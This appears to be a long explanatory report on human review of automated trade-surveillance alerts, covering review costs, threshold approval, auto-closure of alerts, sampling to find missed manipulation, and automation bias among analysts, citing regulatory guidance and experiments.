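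If the probability of manipulation is 0.05, waiting five minutes costs $500, while reviewing a $1,000 order cancellation saves $760. A firm should therefore require human approval even for the cancellation, if the order is still open. A temporary hold would cost $2,375. With these costs, a hold is better than waiting only if the probability of manipulation is above 0.2, so firms should reserve automatic holds for their strongest alerts.

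The firm may not be able to tell from a model's scores which alerts need human review. A score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of accounts with that score are manipulating the market. The firm could check by investigating a hundred alerts with scores near 0.6, but even a careful investigation may not settle what each trader intended. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) explains that confirmed cases are scarce in research too, so many studies use synthetic or simulated manipulation.

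The calculation also treats each error as separate, but software can repeat the same error quickly. Suppose the system mistakes a market maker's normal behaviour for spoofing and cancels 300 of its orders in an hour. At $1,000 each, the cancellations cost $300,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes the spread of mistakes in a cost model for AI agents. The model weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, and the harm per action rises as more actions go unreviewed. In one example, the harm starts at 80% of the review cost, so reviewing nothing would be cheapest if mistakes didn't spread. At the assumed rate of spread, the cheapest choice is to review about 92% of actions.

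Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, so the 92% is not a target. But the effect is a good reason to limit how often a system can act against the same client without approval. Eighteen wrongful cancellations would cost $18,000, just under the $18,750 at which review becomes worthwhile, so the firm could require a person to approve the nineteenth cancellation. It should set a lower limit if it expects the same mistake to affect many clients at once.

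Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and let a real manipulator continue. Sheridan and Parasuraman count both kinds of error. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 10% of correct recommendations, and each rejection gives the manipulator another hour. This adds an expected 0.6 × 0.1 × $2,000 × 60 = $7,200 to the cost of review. Review would then be worthwhile only if a wrong intervention cost more than $41,250. The $500,000 suspension is still well above that threshold, but a less expensive intervention might fall below it.

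The law can also require human involvement whatever the calculation shows. Darapaneni and colleagues treat such rules as limits on which options a firm can choose, so it can't offset a missing legal safeguard with savings elsewhere. For example, a broker can't skip the case-by-case assessment required before filing a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) just because its analysts cost more than the expected harm of a poor report.

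### Approving thresholds in advance

A firm might argue that it already has a human in the loop because a manager approved the thresholds for cancellations and suspensions, and the system only applies them.

This argument works for some actions. When an action must happen faster than anyone can review it, Ghanem proposes moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines what the system may do and within what limits. The actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people audit them afterwards.

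The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, also says that a system applying a simple rule may not be making a decision of its own. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A broker that rejects every order above 50,000 shares is in a similar position, because the person who set the limit knew exactly which orders it would reject.

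A manager who approves a rule that suspends every account with a manipulation score above 90 is judging the rule, not the individual cases. The manager may know from tests that 60% of such accounts are manipulating the market. Approving the rule means accepting that the other 40% are innocent, without knowing which ones they are. When the system then suspends a market maker, nobody has considered whether news about the company whose shares it trades explains the cancelled orders.

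Individual judgement is especially important here because, as *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection* points out, manipulators try to make their trading look ordinary. Any threshold that catches most of them will probably catch some honest traders too. Telling them apart takes evidence about the particular client and morning, which the manager didn't have when approving the rule.

The ICO also says that designing a system is not enough human involvement in significant decisions about individuals. Design happens long before the system makes a decision about anyone. The guidance says that a person must be involved before the firm applies the decision and while it can still be changed. Occasional spot checks don't meet this standard because they miss some decisions.

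The ICO says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision. A five-minute hold on a private investor's trading account probably isn't significant, but an all-day hold might be. If it is, the firm would need to provide the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions, because the system imposes the hold before anyone has looked at the case.

This guidance is about data protection, so it doesn't settle what counts as human analysis under the market-abuse rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person can stop or change a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people watch how the system performs over many cases and adjust it to prevent future harm.

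Approving a threshold is systemic oversight, which is enough for cancelling an order if mistakes do little harm and the firm limits how often they can recur. Suspending an account also needs real-time oversight, because improving the thresholds later won't help a client who can't trade in the meantime. A firm that has approved only the thresholds should say so, and not describe each suspension as having a human in the loop.

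Changes to alert thresholds need their own human approval, because one change can affect thousands of later alerts. Ghanem always has people decide on changes to the limits on automatic action. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to record changes to their surveillance arrangements in writing and keep the records for five years.

The person who approves a change to an alert rule needs to see which alerts it would remove. Suppose the current rule flags cancelled orders at least ten times the size of a sale, and the firm wants to raise this to fifteen. Daily alerts would fall from 200 to 140, and the rule would no longer catch a spoofer whose false orders were twelve times the sale. The approver should examine some of the 60 alerts that would disappear, because the lower count doesn't show whether the new rule is more accurate or just misses more manipulation.

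### Why closing an alert needs a checkpoint

Automatic closure means the system dismisses an alert without human review. If the trading was manipulative, closing the alert allows it to continue. A firm may still treat automatic closure as routine administration because it doesn't block an order or stop anyone from trading.

A wrongly suspended client will usually complain, but people harmed by a wrongly closed alert rarely know that they paid a false price. With the illustrative figures above, manipulation that continues for an eight-hour day costs $960,000. Even if the chance of manipulation is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $960, far more than the cost of five minutes of an analyst's time.

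*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found a similar problem in a cybersecurity simulation, which used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases to compare ways of responding. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the software could isolate suspected attackers if its confidence was high and close alerts it judged benign, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes, but the number of contained cases fell to 17.

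The paper attributes part of the harm from automation to attacks that the model closed. Human reviews fell from 76 a day to six, so a manager who looked only at speed and workload would have considered the change a success. Of the 16 actions the software took each day, two were wrongful. The simulation used attacks on computer systems, so its numbers don't transfer to trading.

Closing an alert can also weaken later investigations. The Commission's regulation requires firms to keep their analyses of potentially manipulative trading for five years, including their reasons for reporting it or not. According to the preamble, past analyses can help a firm recognise repeated behaviour that is suspicious only when viewed as a whole.

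Suppose an account produces one weak alert a week for ten weeks, and the system closes each with a score of 31 out of 100. The analyst who opens the eleventh alert finds ten scores but no explanation of the trading. If the firm argued that it didn't need to record reasons because it never "examined" the earlier orders, it would have to explain why ten alerts received no further analysis.

The checkpoint for closing alerts can be simpler than the one for suspensions, because closing an alert can usually wait until the end of the day. The system could mark alerts for closure but leave them open until a named analyst has examined a selection and approved the batch. If the analyst finds a spoofer among the alerts marked "registered market maker", the whole group should go back for review. The system can remove exact duplicates without approval, since the original alert remains open.

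With batch approval, as with approving a threshold, nobody judges the alerts outside the selection. Batch approval therefore suits only weak alerts, and only if the analyst examines enough of them to have a good chance of finding the system's mistakes.

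## Reviewing alerts that a machine has ranked or closed

Checking a machine's decision to close an alert takes the same work as reviewing the alert from scratch. The spoofing alert from 10:04 shows what that work involves. The timings below are invented and add up to the twelve minutes that a sound review took in the earlier example.

### How an analyst reviews one alert

The analyst first replays the order book, which takes about four minutes. The replay should start before the client's first order and run past the last cancellation, because the flagged seconds alone don't show what the market was already doing. The important details are how long the large buy orders stayed in the book, whether any traded, and how often the pattern occurred (five times by 10:04).

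The analyst spends the next three minutes checking related instruments and positions. Suppose the client also holds options that gain £2,000 for every penny the share price rises. A five-pence rise would then earn £10,000 on the options, a hundred times the £100 gained on the shares. The broker can see only the positions the client holds with it, so the analyst should write down what they couldn't check.

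The analyst then spends three minutes looking for an innocent explanation and asks what else the records would show if it were true. A market maker that withdrew to limit its risk would normally have been quoting on both sides all morning, and some of its large buy orders would have filled in the past month. The explanation is plausible if 60 of 300 such orders filled, but weak if only one did.

A reviewer who finds no motive for a suspicious trade has not shown that the trade was innocent. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter about surveillance at small and medium-sized firms, criticised firms that escalated alerts only when they saw an obvious link between the client and the company or the source of the information. Those alerts were about insider dealing (trading on confidential information that would move the price), but reviewers could make the same mistake with alerts about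 manipulation.

The last two minutes are for recording the reasons. "No suspicious activity" is useless to anyone who reads the file a year later. A second analyst can check each statement in a note such as "Client quoted both sides from 08:00. 60 of 300 large buy orders filled this month. Withdrew after the company's 10:00 announcement."

The analyst closes the alert if the evidence supports the innocent explanation, and escalates it if there are still reasonable grounds for suspicion. An analyst who runs out of time should leave it open. The FCA found procedures that told analysts to look for signs of market abuse but did not describe the signs or the information to consult. It linked such vague instructions to analysts closing alerts they should have escalated.

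### When a model ranks alerts or drafts the explanation

A model that only ranks alerts leaves them all open, but analysts may never reach the lowest-ranked ones. If 200 alerts arrive each day and analysts finish 150, the backlog reaches 1,000 after 20 working days. If a manager then closes the backlog in bulk, the effect is the same as if the model had closed those alerts automatically. To prevent this, the firm can move alerts up the queue as they age and have analysts review a few from the bottom every day.

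A model can also collect the evidence and draft the explanation. DeNigris (2026), in *Fighting market abuse in the age of AI*, recommends generative AI for both tasks, but works in marketing for the surveillance vendor NICE Actimize and gives no test data. This could plausibly save time, because an analyst would no longer have to fetch the client's history from several systems. But an innocent explanation often depends on a single fact, which the draft may get wrong.

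People also close alerts wrongly. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) to Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a London broker fined £338,000, describes a client who in June 2024 bought contracts tracking a share's price. Shortly after the market closed that day, the media reported a possible bid for the company. The client sold the next day for a profit of £433,685. The firm's staff misread the date of the news, thought the client had bought after it came out, and closed the alerts.

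A language model could put the same wrong date in a well-written draft. Every fact in a draft should therefore link to the order record or the dated news item, and the analyst should open the link that the innocent explanation depends on. Replaying the order book before reading the draft also helps guard against automation bias.

When a model closes the alert, no analyst is there to notice the wrong date.

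### The same alerts with and without a model

This example is invented. A large broker's system produces 100,000 alerts a year, of which 100 are real cases of manipulation. Ten analysts each review alerts for seven hours a day, 220 days a year. The broker then introduces a model that closes 80,000 alerts and leaves 95 of the real cases in the queue.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
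| Alerts for people to review | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Alerts per analyst per day | About 45 | About 9 |
| Time for each alert | About 9 minutes | About 46 minutes |
| Real cases in the queue | 100 | 95 |
| Share of the queue that is real | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 210 |
| Real cases that nobody reviews | 0 | 5 |

Analysts have nine minutes for each twelve-minute review without the model, and 46 minutes with it. Suppose they recognise 70% of the real cases in nine minutes and 90% in 46. They would find 70 cases a year without the model and about 86 with it, so the extra time more than makes up for the five lost cases.

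That result depends on how many real cases the rushed analysts were missing. If they already recognised 88% of real cases in nine minutes, the model would reduce the share found to about 86%.

It also depends on the broker keeping its ten analysts. Cutting to two would save eight salaries, but each analyst would again have 45 alerts a day and nine minutes for each. At the original 70%, they would find about 67 of the 95 remaining cases, slightly fewer than the ten analysts found without the model.

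### Why a random check finds so little

The broker could check the model by having analysts review a random sample of the 80,000 closed alerts. If they review a fraction *f* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the five real cases is about 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵.

A sample of 1,000 is 1.25% of the closed alerts, so the chance is about 6%. For a 95% chance, the analysts would have to check about 45%, or 36,000 alerts. At twelve minutes each, that would occupy nearly five of the ten analysts for the whole year. They would also have to recognise the case when reviewing it.

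A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the model works. Even if the model had closed all 100 real cases, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 28% of the time.

A random sample of closed alerts can also help train the model. Some surveillance models learn from analysts' decisions, but analysts don't otherwise review the alerts that the model closes. Reviewing the sample provides a few of these missing decisions, including for types of alert that the model always closes.

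Some firms don't check ordinary closed alerts. At Dinosaur Merchant Bank, the monthly quality check covered only alerts that had already been investigated further and those the system classed as high risk. No document explained what "high risk" meant, and the FCA said compliance staff therefore couldn't readily tell what those alerts were about.

### How many alerts become reports

Regulators publish the number of STORs they receive, but not the number of alerts behind them. The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 were about insider dealing and 679 about manipulation. That was 16% fewer than the 4,527 it received in 2024 (ACA Global, *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*). The FCA also received 302 "market observations", a separate kind of notification, in 2025. Nearly 200 of them were about manipulation (Financial Institutions News, 2026).

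The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025) counts 5,981 STORs in 2024, 8% fewer than in 2023. Including other notifications, the total was 6,763. Of these, 41% were about manipulation and 76% came from investment firms. The figures cover the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

If each of the invented broker's 100 real cases led to one STOR, that broker would account for about 15% of the UK's manipulation reports. Few firms can be filing that many, so the real share of alerts that lead to a STOR may be lower than one in 1,000.

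The FCA's case against Dinosaur Merchant Bank provides a rare count of alerts. For four months, trades from a new order platform never reached the firm's surveillance system. When the firm later ran all 2,194 trades through a new system, it got 2,916 alerts, of which only 193 were about manipulation. The FCA says the review led to "multiple" suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) but doesn't give the number, so the case doesn't show what share of alerts became reports.

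The industry estimate that more than 95% of alerts are false positives is also too loose to show how many are real. If exactly 95% of the invented broker's 100,000 alerts were false, 5,000 would be real. In the example, 99.9% are false, which fits the estimate, and only 100 are real.

Firms find the volume of alerts a burden. In an audience poll reported in A-Team Insight's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Trade Surveillance*, respondents named false positives as the biggest drain on surveillance resources. The poll took place at a webinar sponsored by two surveillance vendors, NICE Actimize and OneTick, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. One vendor's expert on the panel warned that concentrating on false positives can distract firms from missed cases.

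A STOR isn't a confirmed case either. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, says that staff assess every STOR, usually aiming to finish within 30 days. They then either close it or open a preliminary review to gather more information. In 2024, the average time from receipt to the end of this process was 80 days. A firm that wanted to train its model on the regulator's conclusions would therefore have to wait months for them, and might never learn what they were.

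### What tests of triage models found

In 2024, the FCA's *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint* gave nine teams unusual access to realistic data. They had three months to work with a terabyte of transaction reports, order books, news and prices, with identities disguised. A team from King's College London and University College London treated orders as particles in a physical system to detect patterns that ordinary software might miss. The surveillance company SteelEye combined trading data with messages and used a language model to assess possible violations.

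Another company, eflow, compared clients' actions with their past activity to see whether the trading was normal for them, as it explains in the FCA's *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint (July 2024) video Transcript* (2024). This is close to what an analyst does when looking for an innocent explanation. The comparison would clear a market maker that behaves the same way every morning, but it might also clear a trader who has been spoofing for a year.

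The FCA's account of the TechSprint doesn't include error rates. In a presentation the FCA also published, one team, Features Analytics, said its platform reduces false positives by more than 80% while detecting all manipulation. Testing whether it detects all manipulation would require a complete list of the manipulation in the data, which researchers rarely have. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* uses dates from documented enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified rather than innocent. Firms at an industry roundtable, reported in Thought Networks' *The future of market integrity and surveillance*, said vendors can overestimate the reduction in false positives, with some suggesting 70–80%.

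Three tests from 2026 give error rates, but for other kinds of alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* covers money laundering, while *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* cover cyberattacks. In the table, precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the system flags. F1 combines the two in one score from 0 to 1.

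| Test | Data | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* | Money-laundering alerts | Rules: precision 0.18, recall 0.78, F1 0.29 | F1 of 0.41 for a language model alone, 0.51 and 0.56 for two conventional machine-learning models |
| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* | 1,247 security alerts | The earlier approach with the highest F1 missed 40.4% of attacks | The paper's own agent missed 3.1%, with precision of 0.948 |
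| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | Security alerts covering 39 detected attack cases | 32.7 false positives a day without triage | About 3 false positives a day, but 12 to 17 of the 39 cases disappeared |

In the money-laundering test, which is the closest to trading, the language model did better than the rules but worse than both conventional models. The paper's full system, which also retrieves evidence and tests whether the verdict changes when the facts do, did best. This is a reason for a firm choosing a triage tool not to let a language model decide from the alert text alone.

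In the second test, the paper's agent looked up evidence in several steps before deciding. It cost about 11 cents per alert, so the invented broker's 100,000 alerts would cost about $11,000 a year, far less than one analyst. One of the earlier approaches cost about the same but had an F1 of only 0.371, compared with the agent's 0.958, so spending more per alert was not enough by itself. But the paper was testing its own system, and the 3.1% may not hold for spoofing.

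The model in *Dynamic Reasoning* did much worse, losing 31% to 44% of the attack cases that the detection stage had found. If the broker's model lost real cases at that rate, only 56 to 69 would remain in the queue. Analysts who recognised 90% of them would find 50 to 62, fewer than the 70 they found without any model. An agent that could investigate with tools kept more attacks but let through 18.7 false positives a day instead of 2.7.

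Precision also falls when real cases are rare. In a 300-alert subset of the second test, 18% of alerts were attacks, while only 0.1% of the broker's alerts are real. Suppose 20% of the alerts in a test are real, and a model is right about half of those it flags. If only one alert in 1,000 were real and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would be right about once in 250 flags.

These tests therefore don't establish whether a triage model would help a particular broker. The broker has to find out how many real cases its own model misses, and random sampling alone isn't enough to do that.

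### Better ways to find wrongly closed alerts

One improvement is to check more of the alerts that the model nearly kept open. Suppose the broker's model scores each alert from 0 to 100 and closes everything below 20. If 4,000 closed alerts scored between 15 and 20, and three of the five missed cases are among them, a check of 1,000 of those alerts has a 58% chance of including at least one missed case. A random sample of the same size from all closed alerts had a 6% chance.

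Some missed cases won't be near the threshold, because models can be wrong with high confidence. *Dynamic Reasoning* tested a rule that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The rule recovered just six of the 17 cases that one model had missed, and added 4.6 false positives a day. The model had closed the other 11 with high confidence, so checks near the confidence threshold wouldn't have found them. The firm should therefore still take some of its sample from the lowest scores.

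A second model can help with those cases if it works differently from the first. If the first uses the shape of the orders, the second might use data on who profited, including through options or on other venues. Suppose the second model flags 1,600 of the 80,000 closed alerts, including three of the five real cases. Reviewing all 1,600 would take one analyst about 46 working days, compared with more than 1,000 days for the random check of 36,000.

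The two models need to make different mistakes. Two language models that read the same summary will both be misled if the summary gives the wrong date for a news item. Two models trained on the same analysts' decisions may both have learned to dismiss alerts about the same kind of client.

The second source can also be people. Dinosaur Merchant Bank's trading staff sometimes escalated suspicious trades they had noticed themselves, but nobody checked whether the surveillance system had also flagged those trades. The FCA thought such a check would probably have revealed the fault in the system sooner. A firm that uses a triage model can similarly check every case that came from a trader, a client complaint or the regulator to see whether the model had closed an alert about it.

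Simple counts can also reveal a large failure. After the bank introduced its new platform, weekly trades rose by about 45% while alerts fell by 42%, so there were about 60% fewer alerts per trade. The board's monthly reports gave the number of alerts but didn't compare it with earlier months or break it down by type. A broker with a triage model should track closures over time for each type of alert and client. If the share of spoofing alerts that the model closes rises from 80% to 95% in a month, the broker should find out why.

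Finally, the firm should reopen old alerts when a later case names the same trader. Suppose analysts confirm in May that a trader was spoofing, and the model had closed 40 alerts about that trader in the past year. Reviewing them takes one analyst about eight hours and may uncover two of the five missed cases. An order pattern that looked harmless in January can look suspicious once the analyst knows about the spoofing. The review is possible only if the firm has kept the order data and a record of each closure. It also depends on at least one case coming to light, so it won't find a trader whose every alert the model closed.

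The search should cover the client's trades as well as alerts about the client. In August 2024, the FCA asked Dinosaur Merchant Bank about the client who had profited from the bid report. The client had made another £290,536 in July on a different share, again after buying shortly before news of a possible takeover. The bank's surveillance system had not generated an alert for the July trading, so there was none to reopen. The bank submitted a STOR only after the FCA contacted it again in September.

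## Why reviewers defer to the machine and what reduces it

An analyst can open an alert, have all the evidence available and still close it because the software recommended it. Suppose the broker's model gives the 10:04 spoofing alert a score of 12 out of 100 and recommends closure because the client is a registered market maker. The order book replay would show the model is wrong. But several things make the analyst less likely to watch the replay closely or to believe it over the score, and they don't all have the same remedy.

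### How deference arises

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by closing the 10:04 alert on the model's advice, and an error of omission by never checking the client's options because the model's summary doesn't mention them.

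Anchoring is a different problem. An analyst who has seen the score of 12 may do the full twelve-minute review and still end up too close to 12, because they started from that number. Extra time doesn't help much, but hiding the score might. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes a pilot study in which legal experts using a faulty system adopted recommendations based on irrelevant or random factors.

Real cases are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert. In the earlier example, the model closed 80,000 alerts a year, and five of them were real. An analyst who checked 45 of those closures a day would see a real case about once every 19 months. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for targets in images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Finding a target in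 an image is much simpler than judging a trader's purpose, but an analyst who hasn't seen a real case for a year has a similar reason to expect nothing.

Reviewers defer more to a better model. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that as AI improves, people have less reason to make an effort, so a person working with a very good system can do worse than one working with a weaker system. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately.

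Workload matters because checking takes attention. A review of older research, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about. It is less clear whether time pressure alone increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, reports that earlier experiments had conflicting results, and that the difficulty of checking an output may have its own effect.

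Reviewers can also lose the skill to disagree. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that the person in the loop may gradually become less able to check the system. The same could plausibly happen in surveillance. If the model closes every routine alert about market makers, a new analyst may never learn what a market maker's normal trading looks like.

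Finally, blame is often unequal. An analyst who wrongly overrules the model has to explain why, while one who wrongly agrees with it can point to the model. In a firm that has just been fined for a missed STOR, analysts may protect themselves by escalating anything with a high score, which is still deference but produces too many reports instead of too few.

### An experiment with security analysts

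No published experiment appears to have tested trade-surveillance analysts with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The closest one involves people who sort suspected phishing emails. Like surveillance analysts, they work through a queue of mostly harmless items.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and its reasons, one worked without the agent, and the third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved.

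The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing its verdict on two emails in each queue and adding a plausible reason. The table compares the first two groups.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged correctly without the agent | Judged correctly with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 83% | 54% |
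| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 52% | 46% |

The second row matters most for surveillance because it corresponds to a wrongly closed alert. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for those who didn't. This happened even though Bono paid them partly for accuracy and gave four times as many points for recognising a malicious email as for a harmless one.

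When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the analysts agreed with it only slightly more often than the other group would have on its own, and the difference could easily be chance. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails. So deference was mostly a problem when the agent called an email harmless, which gave the analysts a reason to stop checking.

Analysts without the agent caught more of the malicious emails, but the third row shows that they also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones, compared with 14% for analysts with the agent. A "not malicious" verdict seems to have made people less suspicious in general, which helped whenever the verdict was right. Bono had told them that such verdicts were right 95% of the time, so agreeing was reasonable for any single email. But a reviewer who always agrees will never catch the 5% that are wrong.

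Bono concludes that analysts gain little by checking emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent should close them. By his figures, analysts then found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still corrected 54% of them, and automatic closure would have corrected none. A broker could draw the opposite conclusion from the same table and hide the verdict from people who check closed alerts.

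That would also lead reviewers to reopen more alerts wrongly. If the same rates applied to a sample of 1,000 closed alerts, nearly all of them innocent, reviewers would wrongly reopen about 350 without the model's verdict and about 140 with it.

The exact figures warrant caution. The 46% and the 17% each rest on little more than fifty decisions, because each analyst saw only one email that the agent had wrongly cleared. Bono also works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

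### What is known about financial crime

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts at an online retailer produced conflicting results. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts judged payments that the retailer's model had scored as uncertain. They were right 62% of the time with only the transaction data, and 51% when they also saw the model's score.

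*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Half of the payments in the first test were fraudulent, while the second used the actual rate of 15%. The analysts could also refer a payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. This time, when they saw the score, their accuracy rose from 77% to 82% and their average decision time fell from 79 seconds to 51.

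But the analysts caught almost the same share of frauds with the score (49.3%) as without it (48.6%). The improvement came from rejecting fewer honest customers. The analysts also referred 2.2% of payments to a senior colleague, down from 5.9%. In surveillance, a similar change would look like a success on most management reports because analysts would work faster and escalate less, even though they would find no more manipulation.

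Both tests used only three people. In the second, the analysts always worked first without the score and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Research on detecting money laundering has relied on what staff say. In interviews reported in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), employees at one bank worried that labelling alerts low, medium or high risk would bias investigators, and that investigators would waste time working out why an alert had scored so high.

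*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system that finds money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money). The share of its alerts that proved worth raising rose from 61% to over 89%, and analysts said that summaries written by a language model made triage take less effort. But they could also be checking less, and their feedback doesn't show how often they accepted a wrong summary.

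The general pattern of deference probably carries over to trading, because a surveillance analyst faces the same choice between trusting a "close" recommendation and doing the work to test it. But the size of the effect may differ from what Bono found. Bono's analysts took under a minute per email, and each email had a known answer, whereas a sound review of a spoofing alert takes twelve minutes and may still leave the trader's purpose uncertain. Malicious emails also made up a fifth of Bono's queue, while only one in a thousand of the broker's alerts was real.

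### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the analyst decide first. The software hides the score while the analyst replays the order book and records "close" or "escalate", then shows its recommendation. The analyst can still change the decision, but the first answer stays in the record.

Older experiments found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. In the more recent *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also made an identification before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both figures are far below Bono's 46%, but they don't show how much the order helped, because the task was different and nobody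 in the study saw the advice first.

If recording a first judgement adds two minutes to each alert, an analyst with nine alerts a day spends an extra 18 minutes, while one with 45 spends an extra hour and a half and will probably start entering "close" without looking at the alert. A firm with a long queue could require a first judgement only for a random selection of alerts, or for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

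If the queue runs from the highest score to the lowest, analysts can also infer a hidden score from an alert's position, so the hidden-score alerts need to appear in random positions. Even then, the method can't remove the model's influence completely, because some system has already flagged every alert that reaches an analyst.

### Making agreement take as much work as disagreement

Reviewers are more likely to defer to an AI system when disagreeing takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

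The obvious remedy is to require analysts to give reasons for agreeing with the model as well as for disagreeing. This is an inference from the experiment, because the researchers tested only the effect of making disagreement harder. Analysts could also easily get around the requirement by writing "agree with model" 45 times a day or having a language model write something longer.

A better rule would require the analyst to give one fact that they checked and that the recommendation didn't include. For the 10:04 alert, it could be the share of the client's large buy orders that were filled in the past month. Looking this up might take a minute or two, which is less time than writing a page, and the answer is much harder to fake.

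Even when overriding the system takes no more paperwork than agreeing with it, analysts will learn to defer if managers question every override in a meeting and never mention a wrong agreement. The firm could select both overrides and agreements for discussion, and treat an override based on sound evidence as good work even if it proved wrong.

### Shorter queues, rotation and practice

A limit on the queue deals with workload directly. An analyst who spends twelve minutes on each alert can review at most 35 in seven hours, so a broker with 200 alerts a day would need six analysts. If it has two, they can review 70. The main benefit of the limit is that it forces a manager to decide openly what happens to the other 130. Without it, the analysts make that decision themselves by spending four minutes on each alert.

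Lending provides some evidence that tired reviewers add less. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender whose loan officers decide on small-business applications after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers earned the company more profit than the recommendations alone would have. They added more when they collected information the model lacked, and less when they were mentally fatigued. The study used one lender's records and didn't test shorter queues, so it doesn't show what limit to set on reviewers' queues.

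The evidence for rotation is weaker. Oversight can quickly become monotonous, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks.

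This suggests moving analysts between different kinds of work, such as a week of checking closures followed by a week of full investigations, but the workshops didn't test rotation. An analyst who changes client groups every month also has little chance to learn each client's habits.

Practice without the tool is meant to keep analysts from losing their skills. One day in every 20 would take up 11 working days a year for each analyst. Analysts could still clear alerts on those days, but more slowly, so the broker would lose only part of that time. No trial seems to show how much practice a surveillance analyst needs. The practice should include real spoofing cases from the past, because innocent alerts won't teach analysts to recognise spoofing.

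Manipulation is rare, so it can also help to seed the alert queue with known cases. Analysts then see manipulation more often than it occurs in the market, and the firm can measure how much of it they catch.

### A second reviewer

Many firms already use a second reviewer for important decisions. At one bank described in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), separate quality-assurance analysts judge the quality of the model's output, which the analysts who investigate alerts generally don't do.

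How much a second reviewer helps depends on what that reviewer sees. Suppose each reviewer who sees the model's verdict misses 46% of its wrong closures, as in Bono's experiment. If their mistakes were unrelated, two such reviewers would both miss about 21%. In practice the mistakes will be related, because the same score and misleading summary influence both reviewers. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses every case the first one missed, and the rate stays at 46%.

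A second reviewer who sees neither the score nor the first decision is more useful. If that reviewer misses 17% of wrong closures, Bono's figure for people working without the agent, the two reviewers together would miss about 8%. The difference from 21% comes entirely from what the second reviewer sees. The 8% estimate is also optimistic, since some cases are hard for everyone.

A second twelve-minute review of all 20,000 alerts in the broker's queue would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of more than two and a half analysts. Limiting it to the 2,000 alerts with the most money at stake would cut that to 400 hours.

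### When explanations help

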